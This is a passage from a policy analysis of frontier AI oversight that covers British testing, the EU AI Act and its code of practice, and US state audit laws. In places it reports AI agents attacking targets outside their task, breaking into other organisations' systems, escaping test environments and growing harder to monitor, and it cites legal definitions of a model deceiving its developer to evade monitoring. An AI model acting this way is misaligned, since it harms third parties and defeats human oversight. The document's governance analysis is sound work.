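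Governments that test together could be harder for developers to refuse. Britain and the United States agreed on joint tests in April 2024, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar bodies in ten other countries, including France and Japan. Several of these bodies use Inspect, which makes it easier to compare results. Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight 'huge risks' of frontier AI* (2026) reported that Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, called in November 2026 for more international cooperation in testing new models. Joint testing would spread the cost of expensive tests and let small countries benefit from expertise they could not hire.

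It would not give those countries equal standing, however. Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese. A group of allied testers would still depend on Washington for access to the American models, and events in September showed that Washington may want to go first. If its members' combined market were large enough, the group could make testing a condition of sale, but it would then be relying on legal power instead of goodwill.

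Any government can download a model with published weights and test it without permission, for as long as it likes. But it can do so only after release, when nobody can recall the copies.

### What happens inside the company

A tester who receives a finished model can often show that it has a dangerous ability. Showing that it has none is much harder, especially without knowing how the company trained the model or what went wrong during training. The AI Security Institute says it has privileged access to companies' approaches to development, so it has some knowledge of training, but the companies decide how much access to give.

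Testers who wait for a model's release also learn about it late. In November, the institute's directors briefed the prime minister on AI systems that help to build their successors (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). According to Inc. Russia, a business magazine that described the letter at length, they warned that developers increasingly use their most capable models internally for months before the public sees them, and that some models may never go on sale. If so, a test before release would miss the period when a model was already writing the company's software or running its experiments.

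The letter draws on three years of the institute's own research, but much of its evidence on this question came from the developers. OpenAI reported that its researchers each directed AI agents doing the equivalent of almost six eight-hour working days every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. Anthropic supplied a figure for the share of research tasks that Claude led. The institute could assess these numbers and judge what might follow from them, but it could not have produced them itself.

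De Zoete and Burnikell believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, but noted that shortages of computing power or training data might slow progress. The Straits Times article *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* also quotes them as finding "no reliable evidence" that present safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. Without an institute, a minister would have had to get this assessment from the companies or from campaigners who have never seen inside those companies.

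### What a state knows or can demand

Governments have some knowledge that AI companies lack. An intelligence agency may know which weaknesses hostile states are already exploiting, or how far a particular group has got with a biological weapon, so it can judge whether a model's answer would give an enemy anything it doesn't already have. The NSA uses such knowledge in its classified tests. In Britain, Adam Beaumont, the institute's interim director before de Zoete and Burnikell, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals-intelligence agency.

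Secret knowledge helps governments test models better, but it also makes the results harder for developers to challenge. In June, Anthropic could not properly answer officials' concern because they would not describe it. The American order allows agencies to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", which leaves the choice to the agencies. A better rule would let a developer's staff with security clearances see the evidence whenever the government wants a model changed, unless that would expose a source.

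The other advantage a state can have is the power to demand evidence. A law could require a developer to provide the model, the developer's own test results and records of internal use, with penalties for leaving things out. Officials would then depend much less on what the company chose to show them. The European Union has given its AI Office such powers, while the institutes in Britain and the United States can so far only request evidence.

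Britain's jurisdiction limits what such a law could achieve. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report on AI safety by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, observes that most of the advanced models come from companies based in the United States and China. Britain could still make access a condition of doing business there. Stuart Harvey, the head of a data company, made a similar suggestion to ITPro, arguing that Britain "shouldn't need their permission" to look inside the laboratories. A developer might respond by keeping its best model out of Britain, which would hurt British customers without protecting them from foreign attackers who used it. The threat to shut a developer out is more credible from a larger market, or from several countries acting together.

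Legal powers would be of little use to an office without specialists who know what to ask for and can recognise an incomplete answer. Britain's institute already has such specialists, so a legal right to the evidence would probably help it more than another £66 million a year.

### Testing a model and writing a rule

A government that can test a model may still not know what to do about the result. Astra attacked targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs. The institute could measure that rate, but no British rule specifies whether it is too high, or whether 6.3 per cent would have been acceptable. That depends on how much damage people are willing to risk for a more useful product, which expertise in computer security doesn't settle.

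Writing rules takes some different skills. Officials have to define which companies are covered, choose a threshold that a court can apply, and predict how a developer will try to satisfy the rule's wording without serving its purpose. They also have to decide whose losses count. An institute of researchers can advise on all this and warn ministers when a proposed threshold is impossible to measure. The Commons committee concluded that the government, accountable to Parliament, must decide what risk is acceptable, with researchers informing its decisions. That division seems right. It also means that a shortage of researchers is a poor excuse for having no rule, since a government can require developers to report incidents even if it can't run a 32-step attack itself.

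In early December 2026 Britain still had no statute on frontier AI. The committee, which reported on 18 November, found ten gaps in the country's arrangements, including the lack of any legal power to obtain a model or halt its deployment. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) had described a government struggling to agree on how far rules should go and what risks they should address. The pending Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would impose stricter duties on essential services and data centres. It would protect some of the likely victims of an AI-assisted attack, but it would not regulate the development of frontier models.

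The prime minister, Andy Burnham, responded to the institute's letter on 30 November by announcing a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. In the 10 Downing Street release *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he also promised to seek an international "Manchester Compact" during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency and offered other countries the institute's expertise. He asked companies to be transparent and to work with the institute on new standards.

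The institute is therefore starting to draft rules in addition to testing models. Inc. Russia reports that its first drafts will cover the monitoring of frontier models, openness about automated research, and risk management. They will be voluntary, so a developer could adopt the institute's wording and still decide for itself whether it had complied, much as it does with its own safety framework.

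### A permanent agency with statutory powers

Several proposals would back this expertise with binding authority. In the United States, Rasser wants Congress to create an agency to review the security of AI models, with emergency powers written for the purpose. The agency would apply the same procedure to every developer, and allied countries could eventually recognise one another's reviews. If such an agency had existed in June, it could have examined Amazon's claim and required a less drastic step than a worldwide shutdown, such as a repair by a fixed date.

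British MPs on a select committee propose a regulator separate from the AI Security Institute, which would remain a source of technical evidence. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the regulator could demand independent verification of a developer's safety claims. It could also pause risky training, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service whose risks nobody could control. The committee wants the bill in the next session of Parliament.

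The campaign group ControlAI would instead make the institute the regulator. It notes that the government had already promised to put the institute on a statutory footing. With a single body, the government would not have to hire two sets of scarce experts, and the people who had tested a model would decide what to do about it. But a company that now shows the institute more than it has to might stop if the institute's staff could use what they saw to block its product. Aghion and Tirole describe this problem, in which an agent withholds information from a principal who can overrule him.

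The committee's plan preserves that cooperation only if the institute can withhold some of its findings from the regulator, and a regulator could hardly tolerate that in a dangerous case. The better argument for two bodies is that testers should be free to report an inconvenient result without having to defend the decision that follows. Either plan would need a legal right of access, because otherwise companies would disclose less as the regulator became more demanding. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) had already argued that voluntary testing gave too little assurance and that Britain's testers needed statutory powers. It also recommended that they work with sector regulators, since a model's danger depends partly on where people use it.

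Critics of a permanent agency usually object that industry would capture it or politicians would misuse it. Rasser replies that the June shutdown showed the present arrangement is already vulnerable to both, so the task is to design an agency that is better protected.

This answers part of the objection. Officials working without a dedicated agency can also fall under private influence, as the call from Amazon's chief executive suggests. But companies then have to find the right official each time, whereas a permanent agency would give them one office to cultivate for years. Rasser acknowledges the danger by calling for safeguards against capture, and the value of his proposal depends heavily on what those safeguards are.

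Guaranteed access to models would be one of the most useful measures, because testers who can demand a model don't have to stay on good terms with its maker. Publishing the agency's findings, with dangerous details removed, would let rivals and academics see whether it treated one company more gently than another. Neither measure would stop a president who wanted to punish a developer. To guard against that, a statute could require the agency's testers to put their findings in writing before an emergency order took effect, or within a few days if the danger was immediate. A judge reviewing the order would then have some evidence to weigh.

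## The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models

The European Union has legal powers over frontier developers that Britain's testers lack. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to any company that sells AI in the EU, wherever it is based. Legislators set general duties in the Act, and a code of practice turns them into specific measures. Each developer assesses its own models, supervised by the AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The AI Office alone can enforce the rules on models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). National authorities deal with most products that companies build on those models.

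### Duties for all models and for the most capable

Article 53 of the Act covers every general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can perform many different tasks. The developer must document how it trained and tested the model and give the documents to the AI Office on request. It must explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build products on the model. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training material. A developer that releases its model's weights under a free licence is exempt from the first two duties, unless the model carries "systemic risk".

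The Act uses the term "systemic risk" for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause and that could spread through products built on them. Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it, including by attacking it to find weaknesses. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its hardware against intruders.

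The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the same figure that Anthropic later proposed for American law. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the threshold. The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add a model below the threshold or change the threshold itself.

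Compute is useful as a measure because developers can estimate it before training starts. But it is only a rough guide to danger, since better methods can produce a more capable model with the same amount of compute. The Commission can partly correct for this by using its right to add models, but officials first have to notice that a smaller model is dangerous.

Neither article specifies how much testing is enough or how much risk is acceptable. Until the EU has a formal technical standard, a developer may rely on the voluntary code of practice to show that it complies. A developer that doesn't follow the code must still meet the duties and demonstrate "alternative adequate means" of doing so, which the Commission assesses.

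### What the safety chapter requires

The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter contains ten commitments and applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. A developer starts by writing a safety framework and sending it to the AI Office. It then looks for possible systemic risks from each model, and must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

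The developer then estimates each risk from its own evaluations and other evidence, and compares the result with the criteria for acceptable risk it set in its framework. If the risk is too high, the developer must add safeguards, hold back the model or withdraw it. It sends the AI Office a report on the model, normally by the day of release. It must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already passed the process, or the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

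The code also sets deadlines for the Act's duty to report incidents "without undue delay". A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

Signatories also commit to assigning responsibility for risk within the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities that a developer must assign: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance that the system works. These resemble the layers of the White House accord, but a European signatory must describe the arrangement in the framework it sends to the AI Office, whereas an American company can keep its arrangement internal.

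Still, each developer decides how much risk is acceptable. Two companies could follow every step of the code and reach opposite decisions about equally dangerous models because one set a higher limit. The AI Office can dispute a limit, but it would have to argue from the Act's general wording that the company had set it too high.

### How the code was written

The Act left it fairly open who would write the code. It required the AI Office to "encourage and facilitate" codes and allowed it to invite developers to take part. The Commission appointed thirteen independent experts, most of them academics, as chairs and vice-chairs to draft the code. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the process in September 2024, including model developers, companies that build on their models, copyright holders, researchers and campaign groups. They worked in four groups covering transparency and copyright, risk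 assessment, technical safeguards, and governance inside companies. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of machine learning, chaired the group on technical safeguards.

Developers had better access than the other participants because the chairs also held separate workshops with them. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained in April 2025 that this gave the largest technology companies privileged influence, while civil society was mostly limited to written comments and large online meetings. The Commission had a sensible reason for the workshops, since only the developers could explain which measures were technically workable. But developers also had a reason to exaggerate the burden of a measure, and campaigners who were not at the workshops could not contradict them.

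The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline. In the most disputed change, the third draft moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the list of risks that every developer of a highly capable model had to assess to a list of risks for optional consideration. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that assessing threats to fundamental rights and democracy had suddenly become voluntary.

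The final text restored part of what they wanted. A developer must take fundamental rights into account when it looks for further systemic risks, but it may conclude that its model poses no such risks to those rights. The chairs also reduced the number of safety commitments from sixteen in the third draft to ten, but they did so partly by merging commitments, so they gave up less than the drop in number implies.

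Political pressure pushed in the same direction. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told the Financial Times in February 2025 that the EU wanted to help companies apply its AI rules and to avoid creating more reporting duties for them, according to the Romanian report *Uniunea Europeana incepe investitia masiva in inteligenta artificiala*. Donald Trump had by then threatened to retaliate for European fines on American technology companies, and campaigners had no comparable means of pressure. The chairs had independent reasons to shorten a text that developers would have to apply, so none of this proves that they weakened the code to please anyone.

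### Who signed

About two dozen companies had signed the whole code by the start of August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". xAI signed only the safety chapter and described the other parts as harmful to innovation. No Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

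Meta and the Chinese companies must still obey the Act if they offer their models in the EU, but by refusing to sign the code they lose a ready-made way to show that they comply. Signing may also help a company that breaks the rules, because the Commission must consider commitments made under a code when it sets a fine.

The code has started to affect how officials read the law. In November 2026 Virkkunen said that the Act obliges companies to use external experts to test very capable models, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Article 55 requires testing, but the requirement that outsiders do it comes from the code. If Virkkunen's reading prevails, thirteen experts and the people they consulted will in effect have written law for companies that never signed the code. If a company challenges that reading, the Court of Justice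 of the European Union will have to decide, since only it can give a binding interpretation.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Developers had to meet their duties from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. During that year, it talked informally with developers about how they assessed risk. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation and require a developer to reduce risks (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). It can also fine a developer up to €15 million, or up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover if that turnover is above €500 million.

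A developer does not need permission to release a model in the EU, but the Commission can restrict the model's availability there, withdraw it or recall it. This arrangement resembles Aghion and Tirole's contingent delegation, in which the overseer can step in only late and at a high cost.

The Commission's investigative powers also have a gap. The law firm Orrick notes that the Act does not directly empower the Commission to conduct interviews or inspections, unlike the EU's laws on digital markets and services (Orrick (2024)). According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office can now do both when it investigates certain AI systems, which are products built on models. It could therefore question a developer's staff about a chatbot, but apparently could not use the same power to question them about the model inside it.

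The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq. In TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Virkkunen said that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions on safety and about twenty others received questions on copyright and training data. She said the Commission had also sent guidance on how outside evaluators should test a model. The AI Office called its document a "simple request for information", but Mondaq notes that a developer that ignores one or gives a misleading answer risks the full fine.

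OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. Their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems that summer, and both companies had told the Commission before the public learned of it, according to officials cited in Știrile ProTV's *UE a discutat cu OpenAI şi Anthropic după incidentele cibernetice*. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

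By November the Commission was less satisfied with what it had been told. According to ECO, Virkkunen said that officials had received incident reports but had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. A developer with a duty to report can report only what it has noticed, and OpenAI's monitoring had gaps before July.

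On 6 November the AI Office sent both companies more specific questions. It asked how many incidents had happened, which had affected Europe and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that newer models were becoming harder to monitor, Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. According to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*, the companies' replies arrived on 24 November.

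In early December the Commission was planning to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. The Commission had not fined either company.

In June the US government got two models switched off in less than a day. The European process is far slower, partly because a developer has a right to be heard before the Commission acts, except in an emergency. But under that process Anthropic would have known which article it was accused of breaching and could have answered the evidence. The slower procedure seems better for incidents that are already over, but it has not yet been tested on a model that is doing damage while officials wait for a reply.

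### Whether the Act covers a model in testing

OpenAI and Anthropic have a possible defence, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers conclude that the Act does not apply to a model still in testing. A Commission official replied that the rules do not cover the test phase, but do apply once a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market, as in the attack on Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* predicts that this broad interpretation will cause the first legal battles over the Act.

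The official's reading has some support in Article 55, which requires developers to assess risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its use. It would be odd to require this and then exempt a company whose careless development let a model attack strangers. But the article's duties fall on model providers, which the Act defines partly by their placing a model on the market. The defence is therefore stronger for a research model that never went on sale than for one that customers were already using when the incident occurred.

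The answer also matters for models that developers use only internally and that cause no visible incident. On the official's interpretation, the Act would cover such a model only once it got out, so the AI Office could punish poor containment but would have less power to prevent it.

### Staff, scientists and self-declarations

The AI Office had about 60 employees in 2024 and expected to have more than 140, according to *European Artificial Intelligence Office*, an encyclopaedia article copied in March 2026. The Commission was expanding the staff when enforcement began in August. Even the higher number is a poor measure of how well the office can supervise developers, because the office also promotes AI research and adoption, whereas Britain's institute does little except study and test models.

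A report by the think tank Pour Demain found the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate for the enforcement work ahead. It recommended at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise models, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* In November, Pour Demain and two other groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, wrote an open letter to EU leaders. They objected that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations and asked for the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

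Both judgments come from overlapping groups of authors who want stronger regulation, so they are weaker evidence than two separate audits would be. But Virkkunen's admission that she lacked an overall picture supports them, especially since she had good reason to present her office as well informed.

The Commission is trying to reduce its dependence. It is building its own secure environments for testing advanced models and is talking to OpenAI and Anthropic about them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). In the summer it appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser. It has also asked experts for advice on "embedded" evaluations, which involve the kind of continuous inside access that Amodei proposed in September.

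A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts advises the AI Office. Under Article 90 of the Act, the panel can issue a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it belongs in the systemic-risk class but has not been placed there. After an alert, the Commission may evaluate the model or use its other powers, but it does not have to. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer, and panel members may evaluate models on the Commission's behalf.

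Virkkunen convened the panel on 9 October to discuss the summer's incidents, and it gave its advice before the specific questions went to OpenAI and Anthropic. The panel gives the office access to scientists it could not hire full-time. But these scientists can't easily find hidden dangers on their own, because they mostly see what developers publish or what officials choose to share. Bengio, a panel member, helped write the code, so he knows what it was meant to do but is less detached in judging whether it works.

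### Complaints and compensation

A person harmed by a frontier model can do little under the Act. Individuals and organisations can use an online tool to report suspected violations by providers of AI systems that the AI Office supervises. But the tool does not cover the model duties in Articles 53 to 55, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Complainants must identify themselves. They receive a reference number and a confidential review, but the Act gives them no compensation.

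Two other groups can report breaches of the model rules. Employees, contractors and others who work with a developer can do so anonymously through a whistleblower tool. Companies that build products on a model can complain about its developer under Article 89. The port operator in the earlier example, the party that lost money, belongs to neither group. It could write to the AI Office but could not file a formal complaint under the model rules.

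In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help such claimants, businesses as well as individuals. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the harmful output. The port operator would still have had to prove that Calder was at fault, but the presumption might have spared it the hardest part, tracing the damage back through the model. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal, saying it saw no prospect of agreement.

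The new Product Liability Directive remains in place. It treats software, including AI, as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that the manufacturer was negligent. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and presume a defect if it refuses. The court can also ease the burden of proof where technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove. These rules help claimants when the developer holds the records.

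Only natural persons can claim, however, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and lost or corrupted data. The directive excludes property and data used only for professional purposes. If an AI agent deletes someone's family photographs, that person might recover the cost of restoring them. A port that closes for nine days recovers nothing under the directive and has to sue under national negligence rules. Because of the directive's starting date, models released during 2026, including Astra and Fable 5, generally stay under the 1985 rules unless their developers later modify them substantially.

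### Expertise and self-interest

If officials had drafted the code alone in 2024, they would have had few precedents except the companies' own safety frameworks, and the chairs did adopt much of the structure of those frameworks. By consulting the companies, the Commission obtained a text that most leading developers were willing to sign. The text also commits signatories to things no company had to do before, such as giving a public authority a report on each new model and reporting incidents by fixed deadlines. Meta's refusal to sign is modest evidence that the code is a real burden, because Meta would have had little reason to reject a text that industry had simply written for itself.

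The pattern of signatures also fits the less flattering account. xAI accepted the safety chapter, which lets a developer set its own limits on risk, but rejected the copyright and transparency chapters, which give a company less freedom and may require it to reveal what it trained on. OpenAI and Anthropic already had safety frameworks, so signing was less of a burden for them than it would be for a newcomer. The companies' influence on the drafts may matter less than the discretion the finished code gives each company whenever it releases a model.

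Developers know best how to run an evaluation and how long it takes, so their help in writing those parts of the code was worth the risk of bias. They are no better placed than others to decide how much danger the public should accept. Leaving that decision to them was defensible in 2025, when nobody in government had seen enough evidence to set a common limit. The AI Office now receives frameworks and model reports from competing companies and can compare the limits they have chosen, which no developer can do. The code provides for a review at least every two years, so the next is due by summer 2027.

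## American audit laws and private auditors

The European Commission supervises developers with its own officials and a panel of scientists, while American states have turned to private auditors. In July 2026 Illinois enacted a law that requires the largest frontier developers to hire a private auditor every year, and in September California's governor signed two laws on who may do this kind of auditing. To different degrees, these laws resemble an older proposal to let a market supply the expertise that governments lack.

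### Regulatory markets

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, proposed licensing private regulators for AI in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and returned to the idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Under their proposal, a government decides what outcome it wants and licenses several private regulators, which can be companies or non-profits. Every AI company must hire one of them. The regulator works out which technical requirements will produce the outcome and holds its client to them. It can lose its licence if its methods fail the government's tests.

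An ordinary auditor checks a company against rules that somebody else wrote. Hadfield and Clark's private regulator also writes the detailed rules, and the government sets only the goal. They suggest, for example, that a government could set a minimum for consumers' access to credit and let licensed regulators work out how banks can reach it.

Licensing private regulators would appeal to a government short of specialists. Britain's testing institute can't match the companies' pay, but a private regulator can charge its clients enough to cover its specialists' pay. It can also raise money from investors to develop new tests, and a better or cheaper test would win it customers. Officials would need to judge whether the regulator they had licensed could catch a model hiding its abilities, but they wouldn't need to know how to do it themselves.

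Clark's own company would be one of those regulated, and a developer would presumably rather choose its regulator than have the government assign one. The proposal is still stricter than the White House accord, because the private regulator would be accountable to the government for its results.

Competition could also reward lax regulators, because a developer may prefer the private regulator that asks the fewest questions. Only the threat to the regulator's licence discourages this. *Both eyes open* (2023) uses game theory to study how a government should pay private regulators so that they stay alert. Paying them only when they catch unsafe behaviour works badly, because AI companies adjust to how closely the regulators look, which leaves the regulators little reason to invest in better methods. The paper recommends paying regulators by default and withholding the money from any that missed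 something they should have caught, which requires the government to find out what they missed.

### Judging the auditors

A government can measure access to credit every year, but it can't wait to see how many catastrophes a private AI regulator allows. Suppose there are five frontier developers, each with a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year under a careful regulator and a 3 per cent chance under a careless one. The chance of three years without a catastrophe is 86 per cent under the careful regulator and 63 per cent under the careless one. Officials could therefore learn very little from a clean record about which kind of regulator they had licensed.

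Government testers could check a private auditor's work by repeating a sample of its tests, or by planting a known flaw in a model and seeing whether the auditor found it. This would take the same kind of technical capacity as testing models directly, but much less of it. If there were five developers, a public team that rechecked one audit a year would cover a fifth of them.

The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reported that the responsible agency expected to spend $5 million to $10 million a year on an earlier version of the state's auditor scheme, which mainly involved enrolling auditors and taking complaints about them. Checking the quality of auditors' work would cost more. The California Legislature has also asked a consortium to plan a public computing cluster, CalCompute, by 1 January 2027. The cluster is meant to support research, but a state that owned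 such a cluster could use some of it to recheck auditors' tests.

### Five laws in three states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first state law on frontier safety. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report on each new model and notify the state of serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Illinois's SB 315 follows both laws in significant part but adds a requirement for annual independent audits. California's SB 813 and AB 1405 regulate the auditors.

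| Law | Who is covered | Who checks | Who sees the report | Incident deadline | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with revenue over $500 million | State officials; no audit required | No audit report; the public sees frameworks and model reports | 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation |
| California SB 813 | Auditors that apply for a state designation | Designated auditors, if a developer chooses to hire one | The client; the state receives a yearly report on the auditor's methods | None | Loss of the designation |
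| California AB 1405 | From 2029, anyone auditing AI controls needed to comply with California law | Registered auditors | The client | None | Removal from the registry and referral to the attorney general |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds as SB 53 | From 2028, an auditor whom the developer chooses and pays | The developer in full; the state and the public with redactions | 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
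| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds as SB 53 | State officials; no audit required | No audit report; the public sees frameworks and model reports | 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |

Illinois gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, a limit that Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls considerably shorter than California's. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also warn a suitable authority within 24 hours.

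The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) counts theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model as an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single event killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in property damage. A cyberattack qualifies only if the model acted with no meaningful human oversight. In the Calder example, a person directed the break-in at the port, so Calder would probably have had nothing to report. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring counts as an incident even if nobody is hurt, provided the deception materially increases catastrophic risk.

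### What an Illinois auditor may look at

From 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer in Illinois must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it complies with the main section of the state's law. That section requires the developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The auditor therefore compares the developer's conduct with its own framework. If the framework set a reckless threshold for releasing a model, and the developer kept to it, the auditor could truthfully report that the developer had complied.

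Even this is more than California or New York requires, because the developer must open its records to an outside auditor. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes, and must assess the company's internal controls. The developer can require the auditor to read sensitive papers on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking. These restrictions are a sensible precaution against leaks, but they make a long technical inquiry harder.

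Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish it, with a summary, and send a copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It may first remove trade secrets and details whose release would threaten security. Officials who ask to see the report also get a redacted version, so the state has no clear right to read all of an audit it requires. There is good reason to keep an attack method out of the published report, but not to hide it from the attorney general, especially since the same law already exempts unredacted audit reports from public-records requests.

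Under the version of the bill that the Illinois Senate passed, only the attorney general can sue for a breach. The penalties apply to a developer that skips its audit, makes a misleading statement about its safety or doesn't follow its own framework. A first fine of $1 million would be 0.2 per cent of revenue for the smallest company covered, and a much smaller share for the leading ones. Injured people can't sue under the law, but it doesn't affect their other legal claims. A published audit that described ignored warnings might still help the port's operator, since it would be better evidence than most claimants get.

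### California's two laws on auditors

LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* describes an early version of SB 813 in which private bodies would certify AI systems and the certificate might protect developers from liability. By January 2026 the bill proposed a state commission on AI standards, and the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) named an organisation called Fathom as the bill's source. The signed law includes neither the commission nor the liability protection.

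According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide what an auditor must show to become a designated "independent verification organization". The agency must also decide when to suspend or end a designation, and consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. No developer has to hire a designated auditor. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, evidence that an audit took place is relevant but doesn't settle the case.

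Dropping the liability protection was an improvement, because the protection would have let an opinion the developer paid for defeat the claim of someone who had no part in choosing the auditor.

SB 813 creates a voluntary scheme, so the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, its author, overstates the bill's importance by calling it a landmark law that establishes independent evaluations of AI. A list of competent auditors could still become important if insurers or large customers began to insist on a listed auditor, or if an Illinois developer used the list to find one.

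From 2029, auditors must register under AB 1405 before selling an audit of the AI controls needed for compliance with California law, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). They must file their standard procedures and keep their evidence for ten years, and anyone can report misconduct. Laura Bennett, a lobbyist for the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that the law came too early. She testified that the field had no objective standards for judging auditors, so a registry would "breed distrust", Citizen Portal reported. She had a point about the standards, and the signed law requires auditors to follow them only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". But the registry will at least show which methods auditors claim to use, which gives the new profession a starting point for standards.

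California and Illinois have each enacted part of a regulatory market. California will approve auditors but doesn't require frontier developers to hire them. Illinois requires developers to hire an auditor but leaves them to find one with "demonstrated competence". Neither state has set safety outcomes that developers must achieve, although setting outcomes was the government's main task in Hadfield and Clark's proposal.

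### The client chooses and pays

Illinois and California both let the audited company choose and pay its auditor, but forbid payment that depends on the audit's result. Illinois also bars the company and the auditor from holding a financial interest in each other, and California bars auditors from checking systems they helped build.

These rules address bribery and obvious conflicts of interest, but not the auditor's incentive to be hired again. Suppose an auditing firm has three frontier clients, each paying $5 million a year. The law forbids a client to withhold this year's fee over a damning report, but the report could still cost the firm a third of its income every year after that. The Illinois penalties apply only to developers, so under that law a lenient auditor risks only its reputation.

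Reputation gives auditors some reason to be careful, since an auditor known for missing obvious failures would be of little use to a client trying to reassure its customers. Companies also pay their financial auditors, and investors still rely on the results. But since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, a public board has inspected the auditors of American listed companies and can punish them. AB 1405 lets California investigate an auditor after a complaint, but it does not provide for routine inspections, and a client with a lenient auditor has no reason to complain.

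The legislature also loosened AB 1405's limits on auditors taking jobs with their clients. An earlier version would have barred an auditor from doing so for 12 months after the audit. The signed law forbids individuals to seek or accept such a job only while they are working on the audit. An auditor who hopes to join a frontier developer can therefore give it a favorable report and apply for a job there as soon as the work is finished.

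### The Gujarat trial

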